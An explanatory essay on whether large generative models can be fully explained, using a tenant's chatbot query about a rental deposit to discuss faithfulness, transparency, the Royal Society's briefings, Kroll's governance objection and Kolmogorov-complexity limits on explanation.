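# Can Large Generative Models Be Fully Explained, and What Can Transparency Offer Their Users?

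## What it would mean to explain a generative model

A generative model is a trained network that, given an input, defines probabilities over possible outputs and samples one of them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text, while diffusion models mostly generate images. Engineers write the code that trains these networks, but nobody writes the rules by which a trained network turns an input into an output, and even the companies that build the largest models cannot fully describe those rules. Researchers, regulators and users have all asked for explanations, but they often mean different things by the word.

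### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Given the text so far, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that breaks off where the name of Germany's capital belongs: "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a loop that *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. It stops when the draw lands on a special end symbol. The probability of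 a whole reply $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A high probability means that a continuation is typical, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that this is not the same as being correct.

The model's parameters, also called weights, determine the probabilities. They are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets them. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. Later rounds of training reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a check.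 Many current models also learn to write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text generated by the same kind of sampling, before the final answer.

Diffusion models work differently. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to a picture step by step until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). The method now works for text too. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes models that start from masked or random tokens and refine many positions at once. Google's Gemma Diffusion handles blocks of 256 tokens and can revise a token it has already filled in. The question "why did this word come next?" therefore suits most chatbots better than it suits a diffusion model, where the word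 may have changed several times during generation.

### A tenant asks why

Take a tenant who has just moved out of a rented flat. She tells a chatbot that she left scuff marks on one wall and asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The reply is yes. She asks why. (Whether "yes" is right depends on where she lives, what her lease provides and how bad the wall is, so leave that open.)

Part of the explanation may be chance. Suppose the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.7 as the opening token and "No" a probability of 0.2. Of ten tenants sending her exact words, about two would get the opposite advice. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that, at zero, makes the software pick the likeliest token every time, at least in principle. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three leading models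 of 2024 500 hard legal questions, 20 times each at temperature zero. The questions came from US appeals on which the judges had split. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models are old now, and the questions were chosen to be hard. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments from one run to the next.

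Luck aside, her "why" could be any of four questions.

She may want to know which words in her prompt mattered, such as whether "scuff marks" made the difference or the model would have produced "yes" for almost any sentence containing "landlord" and "deposit". She may want to know what computation turned her prompt into the reply, or what would have changed the answer. Most likely, she wants to know whether the answer is legally correct.

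*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separates "why" questions from "why-should" questions. Her legal question, why anyone should accept this, is the second kind. Statutes, her lease and perhaps a tribunal settle it, rather than anything about the model. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a south London tenant used AI to prepare a challenge to a rent increase. The property tribunal decided the increase was unjustified and cut the rent by about $279 a month, and a perfect account of the model's arithmetic would have added nothing to the case.

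The question of what would have changed the answer is ambiguous in a different way, because it can be about the model or about the law. Writing "withhold" instead of "keep" might flip the model's output without changing her rights. A dated photograph showing the scuffs on the day she moved in might substantially change her legal position, but it can't affect the model's output unless she uploads it.

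In practice, too, a response can reach the right outcome without being trustworthy. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model from 2024 on tenancy questions from New South Wales. Without added safeguards, the model reached the right outcome on 82.3% of 300 test questions, but only 58.7% of its responses counted as trustworthy. A trustworthy response needed the correct legal context, applicable evidence that supported its claims, and a sound decision to answer rather than ask for a missing fact. At least 23 in every 100 responses were therefore accurate but failed this standard. Some relied on the wrong kind of tenancy or on a source that did not support the claim. A stronger model would presumably score better on both measures, but a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the gap. Bad tenancy advice can have serious consequences. *Danish man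 is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction* (Thorsen, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over advice about rent, though the man's allegations have not been proved.

### Two meanings of "black box"

If the tenant keeps asking the question about computation, someone will probably tell her that the model is a black box. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, uses the phrase for models "too complicated for even expert users to fully understand". In a footnote, it also applies the phrase to proprietary models that users cannot access, which is a different problem.

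With a closed model, a user sends text and gets text back, and the company keeps the weights private. It could publish them but chooses not to, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets. With an open-weight model, anyone can download every parameter and record every intermediate number, but they may still be unable to explain how the model produces its output. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that researchers can have such a complete description of a network, but that neither the two of them nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

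Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, complains that people confuse "we cannot look inside" with "we have not finished understanding what we see." Henry argues that the first is true only from outside the company's interface, while the second is normal for a young science. Henry compares this to research on the worm *C. elegans*, where biologists have had the full wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little understanding total access can bring, even with 302 neurons. A regulator can order a company to hand over its weights, but no order will produce an understanding of them that nobody has.

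### Five properties a system can have

The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* lists five words that people use for what they want from an AI system, and warns that usage is inconsistent. The distinctions between the words still hold up well, although the list predates ChatGPT and the Society has since archived the paper's web page with a notice that it may not reflect the Society's current position.

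| Term | What it implies | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Some understanding of how the technology works | A specialist can follow how the model gets from her prompt to "yes" |
| Explainable | A wider range of users can understand why or how the system reached a conclusion | She can follow it herself |
| Transparent | Some access to the data or the algorithm | She, or someone acting for her, can see the weights, the training data or the test results |
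| Justifiable | An understanding of the case in support of the outcome | Someone can set out the legal grounds for "yes" |
| Contestable | Users have the information they need to argue against the outcome | She knows which rule and which facts to dispute |

A system can have some of these properties without the others. If the chatbot runs on an open-weight model, it is transparent to the tenant in a strong sense, but a file of several billion numbers doesn't help explain it to her. A housing lawyer who reads the reply may see that the lease and the statute support it, which makes the answer justifiable even though neither the lawyer nor the tenant knows what happened inside the model. If the reply names the clause it relies on, the tenant can look the clause up and argue that it does not cover scuff marks, even if the company has disclosed nothing. That gives her contestability without transparency,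 at least on the Society's definition. To challenge an output in practice and have it reconsidered, she also needs someone who is obliged to consider her objection.

Transparency in the wider sense means access to information about a system's data, design, tests, limits and use. It doesn't have to include an explanation of how the system works. For example, a notice that the chatbot gets one in six tenancy questions wrong would be a form of transparency, and might be the most useful information the tenant could read.

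### Local, global, faithful, plausible, persuasive

An explanation can be local, accounting for one output, such as the chatbot's "yes" to this tenant, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour in general, such as when it gets deposits wrong. The Royal Society expected users mostly to want local explanations and developers to need global ones. That seems right, though a tenant deciding whether to trust the chatbot at all could also use a global explanation.

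They also differ in how accurately they describe the model's reasoning. Suppose the chatbot justifies its "yes" by saying that scuff marks count as damage beyond normal wear. This is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer. It is plausible if it sounds right to her. It is persuasive if it makes her more willing to accept the "yes" and give up the deposit. It is faithful only if the scuff marks actually moved the model towards "yes". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans.

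Many researchers treat plausibility and persuasiveness as one property. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. It helps to separate the two properties, because the tenant may find a reason sensible and still not be persuaded, or be persuaded by a string of statute numbers that she never checks and that doesn't sound like a reason at all. A faithful explanation may be neither plausible nor persuasive. For example, "The words 'landlord' and 'keep' close together raised the probability of 'Yes'" could be exactly what happened, and she would be right to find it a poor reason for losing her money.

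Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst possible outcome. Chatbot users can easily make the same mistake, because a chatbot explains its answer using the same process that produced the answer, without access to information about how the answer arose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) endorses this argument. Testing whether an explanation is faithful is harder than defining faithfulness.

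### What "full" demands

Full explainability requires a single account of the model that is complete, faithful and understandable by a person. A complete account covers every input the model could receive and gives the correct probabilities for its outputs, since the model samples them and no account could predict each random draw. A faithful account correctly reports what produces the outputs. An understandable account is one that a person can take in and use to work out what the model will do. That person may be an expert, so the tenant might still need the account explained in simpler terms.

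Completeness and faithfulness are easy to confuse. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports an earlier experiment that varied them separately, under the names completeness ("the whole truth") and soundness ("nothing but the truth"). The explanation "Without the scuff marks, this prompt would have produced 'No'" may be faithful, but it covers only one case. A table of every possible prompt with its output probabilities would cover every case but misrepresent how the model works, because the model does not look answers up.

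An account of a simple system can meet all three demands. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. If a program plays by those rules, a person who learns them has a full explanation of the program.

For a generative model, one candidate is always to hand: publish the weights, along with the code that runs them. Gilpin and colleagues call the disclosure of all operations and parameters "a perfectly complete explanation", and it is easy to see why. Anyone with a large enough computer can feed in any prompt and get the model's probabilities. The account is faithful too, since it *is* the computation rather than a description of it. (A commercial chatbot adds filters, web search and other software around the model, so a complete account of the product would need those as well.)

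But nobody can understand a complete record of a model's arithmetic. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million parameters, performs some ten billion operations to label one picture. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 300 years. The open-weight text models that Kuleshov and colleagues survey have between 3 and 100 billion parameters. Even if a tenant could finish checking the arithmetic, she would only confirm that "Yes" came out at 0.7, which is roughly what she knew at the start.

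A full explanation would have to be much shorter than the weights and still get every case right for the right reasons. Gilpin and colleagues considered it difficult to achieve completeness and interpretability together. The claim that a full explanation is unattainable is stronger and needs its own argument.

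## The Royal Society's account and the statistical complexity behind it

In its 2019 briefing, the Royal Society gave a short argument for why much of modern AI is hard to understand. It takes up two sentences in the original, and a reader can break it into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine-learning systems often use vast amounts of data and complex algorithms to find patterns and make predictions.
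2. The relationships that these systems construct between their inputs are statistical.
3. Complexity and statistical relationships, taken together, make a system difficult to understand.
4. Therefore even experts, including a system's own developers, find it difficult to understand.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two premises. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third, which the Society did not defend separately. The conclusion is fairly modest, because "difficult" leaves room for success. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing from the following year, goes further, saying that a full understanding of how a deep-learning system reached a decision may be "difficult or impossible". "Impossible" is a very different claim from "difficult", and the four lines above do not support it.

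The Society contrasted learned systems with symbolic AI, an older approach in which people write down knowledge and rules of logic for a computer to apply. A symbolic program for deposit disputes might contain the rule "if the damage is ordinary wear, the landlord may not deduct for it", and a housing adviser could trace which rules led to the answer. But the Society added that symbolic systems have problems too, since people often need some level of abstraction to make sense of large-scale reasoning. Size therefore seems to matter more than statistics in making a system hard to follow. A rule-based program needs no statistics, so if it becomes hard to follow as it grows, the cause must be its size. And a small statistical model can be easy to follow. Stuff's *how ai can understand how algorithms work* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices by giving each feature of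 the house a weight and adding up the results, so that anyone can see what each feature contributed.

The briefing describes two kinds of remedy. Developers can restrict a model's complexity or design so that a person can follow it, for instance by using a short list of decision rules. Or they can keep the black box and examine it with a second method, such as rerunning the model with some inputs changed, estimating which inputs mattered most, or fitting a simpler model that gives roughly the same outputs.

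One of the Society's examples shows how much good design can help make a system explainable. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital used more than 14,000 retinal scans to build a system that detects eye disease with two neural networks. The first marks features such as haemorrhages on a map of the scan. The second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis, with a percentage for its confidence. Doctors can examine the map and disagree with it, even if they cannot follow the arithmetic in either network.

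It's hard to see how to do the same for a chatbot. No short list of rules can answer questions about deposits, tax and poetry, and there is no obvious halfway stage, such as a map, that a tenant or her lawyer could check. The second family of methods can be applied to any model, but the Society warned that its explanations can be plausible but inaccurate. The briefing came out three years before ChatGPT, so its examples were things like photo tagging, voice assistants and risk scores for offenders rather than chatbots.

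The Royal Society returned to the subject in May 2024 with *Science in the Age of AI*, a report with contributions from more than 100 scientists. This time it focused on researchers who use AI tools rather than people affected by AI decisions. The report found that work done with these tools is hard for other scientists to check or repeat because the tools are black boxes and sometimes proprietary. It attributed this to poor documentation, limited access to code, data and computing power, and poor understanding of how the tools reach their conclusions. The Royal Society's press release, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), added that AI can still generate useful insights when researchers cannot explain its outputs.

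The 2024 findings describe a consequence of the difficulty more than a reason for it. They also group together obstacles that need different solutions. Publishing the code, data and model would let a second laboratory rerun an experiment, but it would not help either laboratory understand the model.

### Why the effect of one input depends on the others

"Complex" can simply mean large, but a sum of a million terms is still only a sum. Deep networks differ from the house-price model in another way as well, and the difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let each $x_i$ be 1 if some feature is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. A linear model computes a score

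$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where the $w_i$ are its weights. Adding feature 7 changes the score by $w_7$, whatever else is in the input. Someone who has learned the weights one at a time has learned the whole model.

A deep network passes its input through many layers. If each layer only took weighted sums, the extra layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Designers therefore put a nonlinear step between the layers. One common choice replaces every negative number with zero. Here is a single unit of that kind, with made-up weights, looking for two words in the tenant's message:

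$$h = \max(0,\; x_{\text{landlord}} + x_{\text{deposit}} - 1)$$

The unit gives 1 if the message contains both "landlord" and "deposit", and 0 if it contains only one of them. Adding "deposit" therefore changes the output only when "landlord" is also present. Someone could split the credit evenly between the two words, but that would be a convention. Even for one unit with two inputs, there is no single answer to how much a word mattered.

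The number of possible combinations grows very fast as features are added. Thirty yes/no features form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and, counting subsets of all sizes, $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. In the worst case, each subset has its own effect, and an exact description of the model needs about a billion numbers, where a linear model needs about 30. A chatbot's input is much larger, with about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

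These figures are frightening but don't prove much. The rule "answer yes if at least 16 of the 30 features are present" depends on every feature, and the effect of each feature depends on the others, yet the rule covers all billion cases in a single line. Counting combinations shows only how complicated a model could be, while the Society's argument depends on how complicated a particular trained model is.

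In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar predicts that explanation will become "increasingly and perhaps intractably challenging" as models grow, and that people may have to give up expecting a reason for every prediction. This seems likely to me as a trend, but the same caution applies, because more parameters do not guarantee behaviour that is harder to describe. Sarkar also thinks it would matter less than people fear if explanations failed to keep up, since a model can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are wrong.

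In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) are more precise, naming four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow.

- **Linearity.** The output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, so a person can extrapolate.
- **Monotonicity.** More of an input always pushes the output in the same direction. If longer tenancies raised the score up to three years, lowered it until five and then raised it again, few people could keep track.
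- **Continuity.** Small changes in the input produce small changes in the output, without sudden jumps.
- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of variables. People can plot two or three, and beyond that they lose sight of how the variables interact.

Language models largely lack these properties. Their probabilities are neither linear nor monotonic in the words of the prompt, and a prompt can run to thousands of tokens. Continuity hardly applies to text, because a word like "keep" can't change gradually into "withhold".

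All four properties affect whether a person can run the model in their head. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls this simulatability, and Selbst and Barocas treat it as a minimum requirement for understanding. Simulation can be partial, as when someone knows how a few inputs affect the output, or complete, when someone can work out the correct output for any combination of inputs. A full explanation of a generative model would have to make complete simulation possible, at least for the probabilities. Partial simulation is much easier to achieve and may be enough for many purposes.

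### What the statistics add

Machine learning finds patterns that help predict an outcome, but these patterns need not be reasons for it. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. The correlation may be strong because people with higher incomes tend to dress better, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Selbst and Barocas quote a stranger example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast.

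A chatbot could pick up similar patterns from text. Perhaps people who confess to damage in the first sentence of a question usually get the answer "yes", and the tenant's confession raises the probability of "Yes" for that reason. This example is speculative. The pattern might predict the right answer quite well, but it would still be a poor reason to give a tribunal.

According to the Royal Society, explanations that mention causes are often more accessible or convincing than those that mention probabilities, even when the mechanism is statistical. But restricting models to real causes wouldn't necessarily make them easier to understand. Selbst and Barocas point out that causes can be as complicated and unexpected as correlations, especially in human behaviour, where mood, sleep and food may all affect what someone does.

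Generative models also draw their outputs at random, a statistical feature that the briefing did not discuss. The tenant might find this the oddest thing about the chatbot, but it is the easiest part to explain. Kroll argues that developers can make even systems that need randomness fully reproducible, and blames any failure to do so on poor engineering. That argument would also apply to the legal questions on which leading models contradicted themselves at temperature zero. But making the chatbot's "Yes" repeatable would not explain why its probability was 0.7, which is the hard question.

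### Three good reasons and 997 small ones

Size can defeat an explanation even when a model has no nonlinear steps at all. Suppose a simple program reads the tenant's message, scores it on 1,000 features and adds up the contributions. It converts the total $s$ into a probability with a standard formula:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A total of zero gives 50%, a positive total gives more and a negative total gives less. Three features make large contributions: the scuff marks add 0.5, the tenant's admission that she made them adds 0.4, and the word "keep" adds 0.3. That comes to 1.2. The other 997 features are trifles such as a comma, a greeting or the length of a sentence, and each one subtracts 0.002. The total is

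$$s = 1.2 - 997 \times 0.002 = 1.2 - 1.994 = -0.794$$

so the probability of "yes" is about 31%, and the program's likelier answer is "no". With the three large contributions alone, the probability would have been about 77%.

Now someone asks the program's developer for the main reasons behind the output. The developer lists the three largest contributions, each at least 150 times the size of any contribution left out. Every item on the list is true, but together they suggest the wrong answer. The developer would have to list 604 contributions, from largest to smallest, before the running total fell below zero.

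Miller (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, writes that it is easy to write a program that combines a million variables into one decision, and that experts who fully understand the algorithm often cannot say why it made a particular decision. The Royal Society's briefing notes that human explanations are selective, drawing on only some of the factors behind an outcome. Selecting factors works when a few of them dominate, which is not the case in programs like these.

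However, what happened can be described briefly and accurately by saying that three factors favoured "yes" and a great many minor ones together outweighed them. The tenant could not use this description, but it is true and gives the right answer. The example therefore counts against explanations that list a few top reasons, but it does not show that every brief explanation must fail.

The example also depends on all 997 small contributions having the same sign. If each were equally likely to add or subtract 0.002, independently of the rest, they would mostly cancel out. Their sum would usually lie within about 0.13 of zero, which would keep the probability of "yes" between roughly 75% and 79%, and the three main reasons would be a very good explanation. Researchers have to measure whether small contributions cancel or add up in a real model, because they can't tell from the number of variables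 alone.

### Too complex to follow, or too strange to accept

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that the Society's argument treats as one. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot take them in. It is nonintuitive when people can see what the rules are but cannot sensibly explain why they hold. Selbst and Barocas chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because the relationships in such a model need not contradict anyone's expectations, and people may have no intuitions about them.

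A model can have either problem without the other. Ohm's rule about shoes and fruit is short, but it makes no sense. A tax code might have thousands of provisions that each seem reasonable, yet nobody could hold all of them in mind. The 1,000-feature program has some of both problems, since there are too many contributions to remember and no obvious reason why a comma should count against a landlord.

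Inscrutable and nonintuitive models also need different remedies. People need a description of an inscrutable model's rules that they can follow, but with a nonintuitive model they need to know why the rules are what they are, which a clearer description won't tell them. Selbst and Barocas complain that both the law and the technical research concentrate on inscrutability, though a model that people can follow perfectly may still rest on grounds that nobody should accept.

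Their distinction splits the Royal Society's third premise into the claim that complexity makes a model inscrutable and the claim that the statistical nature of what it has learned makes it nonintuitive. Only inscrutability prevents a full explanation, because a full explanation has to be complete, faithful and understandable but does not have to be sensible. If a researcher found five bizarre rules that correctly gave a chatbot's probabilities for every prompt and described what the network really computes, the chatbot would be fully explained, even if the tenant were rightly appalled by the rules. The second premise therefore adds very little to the question of whether a full explanation is possible, and the argument has to rest on complexity.

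Selbst and Barocas built their categories on Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which traces opacity to three sources: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and machine learning at a useful scale works in ways that do not match how humans reason. Disclosure can end secrecy, and education or a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, though a language model's code reveals little without the weights. Selbst and Barocas argue that neither problem is unique to machine learning, since a bank manager can also keep a lending policy secret or write it in jargon. The mismatch with human reasoning would remain even if a company disclosed everything to experts, and the Society's argument relies only on this third source.

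### Kroll's objection

Kroll rejects the idea that any computer system is wholly inscrutable. This objection appeared in a Royal Society journal a year before the briefing, which cites it. Kroll argues that people who call a system inscrutable make a category error, because they look for understanding in the machinery when they should look at the people who built and deployed it.

Kroll's argument starts from the fact that people build systems for a purpose. Before a company uses a system, someone decides that it is good enough, and that person must have reasons for thinking so. Outsiders can ask for those reasons, including what the system was supposed to do, which alternatives the designers rejected and how anyone knows that it works. They can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If nobody can answer the questions, or the company blocks the measurements, Kroll blames the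 company's choices and its power over the people affected. Kroll calls using a system that nobody has properly validated "malpractice".

Two of Kroll's examples show why this is a serious argument. An advertising company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advert, but it knows from click-through rates that the system makes money, so it pays to keep the system running. The other example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had no account of the tool's inner workings, but it compared the scores with what happened later and found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

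The Society agreed with much of this. Its briefing mentions systems for sorting post and recommending products, which companies can use without worrying much about explanations because mistakes have minor consequences and the systems have a good record. It also reports on citizens' juries from 2018, whose members cared more about accuracy than explanation in healthcare but valued explanation highly in criminal justice, where someone might want to challenge a decision.

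But Kroll's objection is mostly about governance, and it doesn't make the mechanism any easier to explain. Kroll claims in the paper's abstract that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, but concedes in the body that learning technologies are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level" and that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanisms completely. Even a well-run company with excellent records might be unable to explain how its model works.

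Kroll's appeal to design goals also works better for the systems of 2018 than for a chatbot. A credit model has one job, and a regulator can ask how the lender knows the model does it well. A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot list in advance everything people will ask it to do. Its designers may never have considered rental deposits, so the tenant may learn very little about her question from their reasons for releasing the model.

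That leaves measurement from outside, which works well for chatbots. The New South Wales test of tenancy advice, for example, exposed answers that were accurate but untrustworthy, without explaining how the model works internally. But a test covers only a sample of questions. If a chatbot answered 300 randomly chosen tenancy questions without a mistake, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million such questions a year, that would mean up to 10,000 wrong answers, and the test would not show which tenants would receive them.

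## Whether a short explanation can be completely faithful

A full explanation of a model would cover the questions that a test leaves out, but it would have to be far shorter than the model's weights. Whether such an explanation can exist is partly a mathematical question, and since 2025 several researchers have tried to answer it using a measure of complexity from the 1960s.

### The length of the shortest program

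The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million digits, but a program of about 60 characters can print it by adding "01" to an empty string a million times. If the two million digits came from coin tosses instead, almost certainly no program would be much shorter than one that stores the digits and prints them.

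Fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ binary digits can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. There are $2^n$ such strings, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs have fewer than $n-10$ digits, and each program prints at most one string.

The choice of programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. More seriously, no algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. The program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. In practice, people can show that an object is simple by finding a short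 program for it, but they can seldom prove that a particular object is complex.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. The rule "answer yes if at least 16 of the 30 features are present" can be written as a very short program, so its complexity is low even if the network that learned it has a billion parameters.

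### The complexity gap

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applied this measure to explanations. A model is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is a function $g$ that approximates $f$ and that people can interpret. Their complexities are $K(f)$ and $K(g)$. By the complexity gap theorem, if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer assumed, then the explanation's output differs from the model's on at least one input.

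Suppose $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. The two would then be the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. But the length of that program is less than $K(f)$, by definition the length of the shortest program for $f$. This is a contradiction, so $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input.

The theorem covers every possible method of explanation because it follows directly from the word "shortest" in the definition. It does not estimate $K(f)$ for any real model.

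"Simpler than the model" also means something different here from "shorter than the file of weights". Imagine a network that learns chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess, the training code and the random seed would fit into a book, and anyone who ran them on suitable hardware would reproduce the network's millions of weights. The network is therefore no more complex than the book, even though the book doesn't explain how the network plays. The same approach wouldn't give a shorter description of a chatbot, because a chatbot's training data takes up more space than its weights, but some other shorter program may exist.

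The theorem also guarantees only that a simple explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter post about these results, points out that this input may never occur in use. For a model that reads retinal scans, a simple explanation could match the model on every realistic scan and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. This holds only while the inputs stay the same, and the post warns about new groups of patients, new sensors and adversaries who look for inputs where the explanation fails. Chatbots attract many such adversaries, so their developers have less reason than the makers of a scanner to assume that the explanation will fail only on inputs that never occur.

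An explanation of a generative model may disagree with the model only trivially. Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. That distance matters if the outputs are "disease" and "no disease". But if they are probabilities, an explanation that gives 0.7000001 where the model gives 0.7 counts as incorrect, and the lower limit is practically zero.

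### Explaining one neighbourhood at a time

A local explanation never has to be longer than a global one, since an explanation that works everywhere also works near any particular input. Rao claims that for smooth models, whose output never changes faster than some fixed rate, the length of a global explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, while the length of a local one grows only with a logarithm.

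The exponential figure comes from dividing the input space into small cells and recording one output for each. With 30 variables and ten divisions along each, there are $10^{30}$ cells. Like the earlier count of feature combinations, this is only an upper limit. Rao also notes that real data may occupy a small part of the space. If inputs with 1,000 variables lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10.

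The local result is less helpful than it sounds, because the "explanation" in the proof is a single number. Suppose that the model's output changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and that an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then "about 0.7" is an adequate account of the model for every input within 0.05 of the tenant's. She could hardly object to its accuracy, but she wanted to know why the answer was yes. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the area into small pieces and assumes that a short program can return the right number for each. The program would have to get those numbers from somewhere, and storing them takes up the space that the proof was supposed to save. So the proof works only for small neighbourhoods. (It is also unclear what a distance of 0.05 between two prompts would be.)

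Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible explanation error at once, so regulators must limit the models, tolerate errors or settle for explanations people cannot follow. A rule that demands "full explainability" without naming an acceptable error would be contradictory.

If a model is more complex than any explanation a person could absorb, no such explanation can match it exactly on every input. It does not follow that the error must be more than negligible. Rao writes that the error stops being negligible as the gap between the model and the explanation widens, but the theorem's lower limit on the error is the same however wide the gap is. Whatever the law now requires, regulators who accept small errors may be asking for something possible.

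### Complex tasks and long explanations

The complexity gap theorem leaves open how complex a good model has to be. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, tried to fill that hole by linking the length of an explanation to how well a model performs at a complicated task. Their theorem allows for random sampling, so it applies to language models and diffusion models. For every model, prompt $x$ and output $y$:

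$$-\log Q(y\mid x) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y\mid x) + c$$

- $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $x$. Its negative logarithm, the log-loss, measures how badly the model predicted $y$. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three.
- $e$ is a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with the prompt $x$, and $|e|$ is its length in characters.
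- $L$ is the largest number of bits that a character can take up, which is 7 for plain English text.
- $2\log(L|e|+1)$ is a small overhead for marking where the explanation ends.
- $C(y\mid x)$ is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of $y$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$.
- $c$ is a negative constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the output.

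An explanation $e$ is "completely faithful" here if a fixed program, the interpreter, can read $e$ and calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. This is what an earlier section called completeness, limited to one prompt. An explanation could meet this definition and still misdescribe the mechanism. Suzuki and Wang add that their result also covers explanations of the mechanism if one counts the model's internal numbers as part of its output.

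The proof gives a recipe for reproducing $y$. Someone who has the prompt and the interpreter uses the explanation to calculate the probabilities of all possible outputs. A standard coding method then gives shorter labels to likelier outputs, and the label for $y$ takes about $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ bits. Together, the explanation and the label are in effect a program for $y$, and no such program can be shorter than $C(y\mid x)$.

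Suppose the model works in a complex environment, so that $C(y\mid x)$ is large for a typical good reply. If the model also performs well, the log-loss is small, and if the explanation is completely faithful, the inequality applies. The explanation must then be long enough to make up the difference. If a long explanation is not interpretable, a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma and prove a version for averages over all the prompts and replies that the environment supplies.

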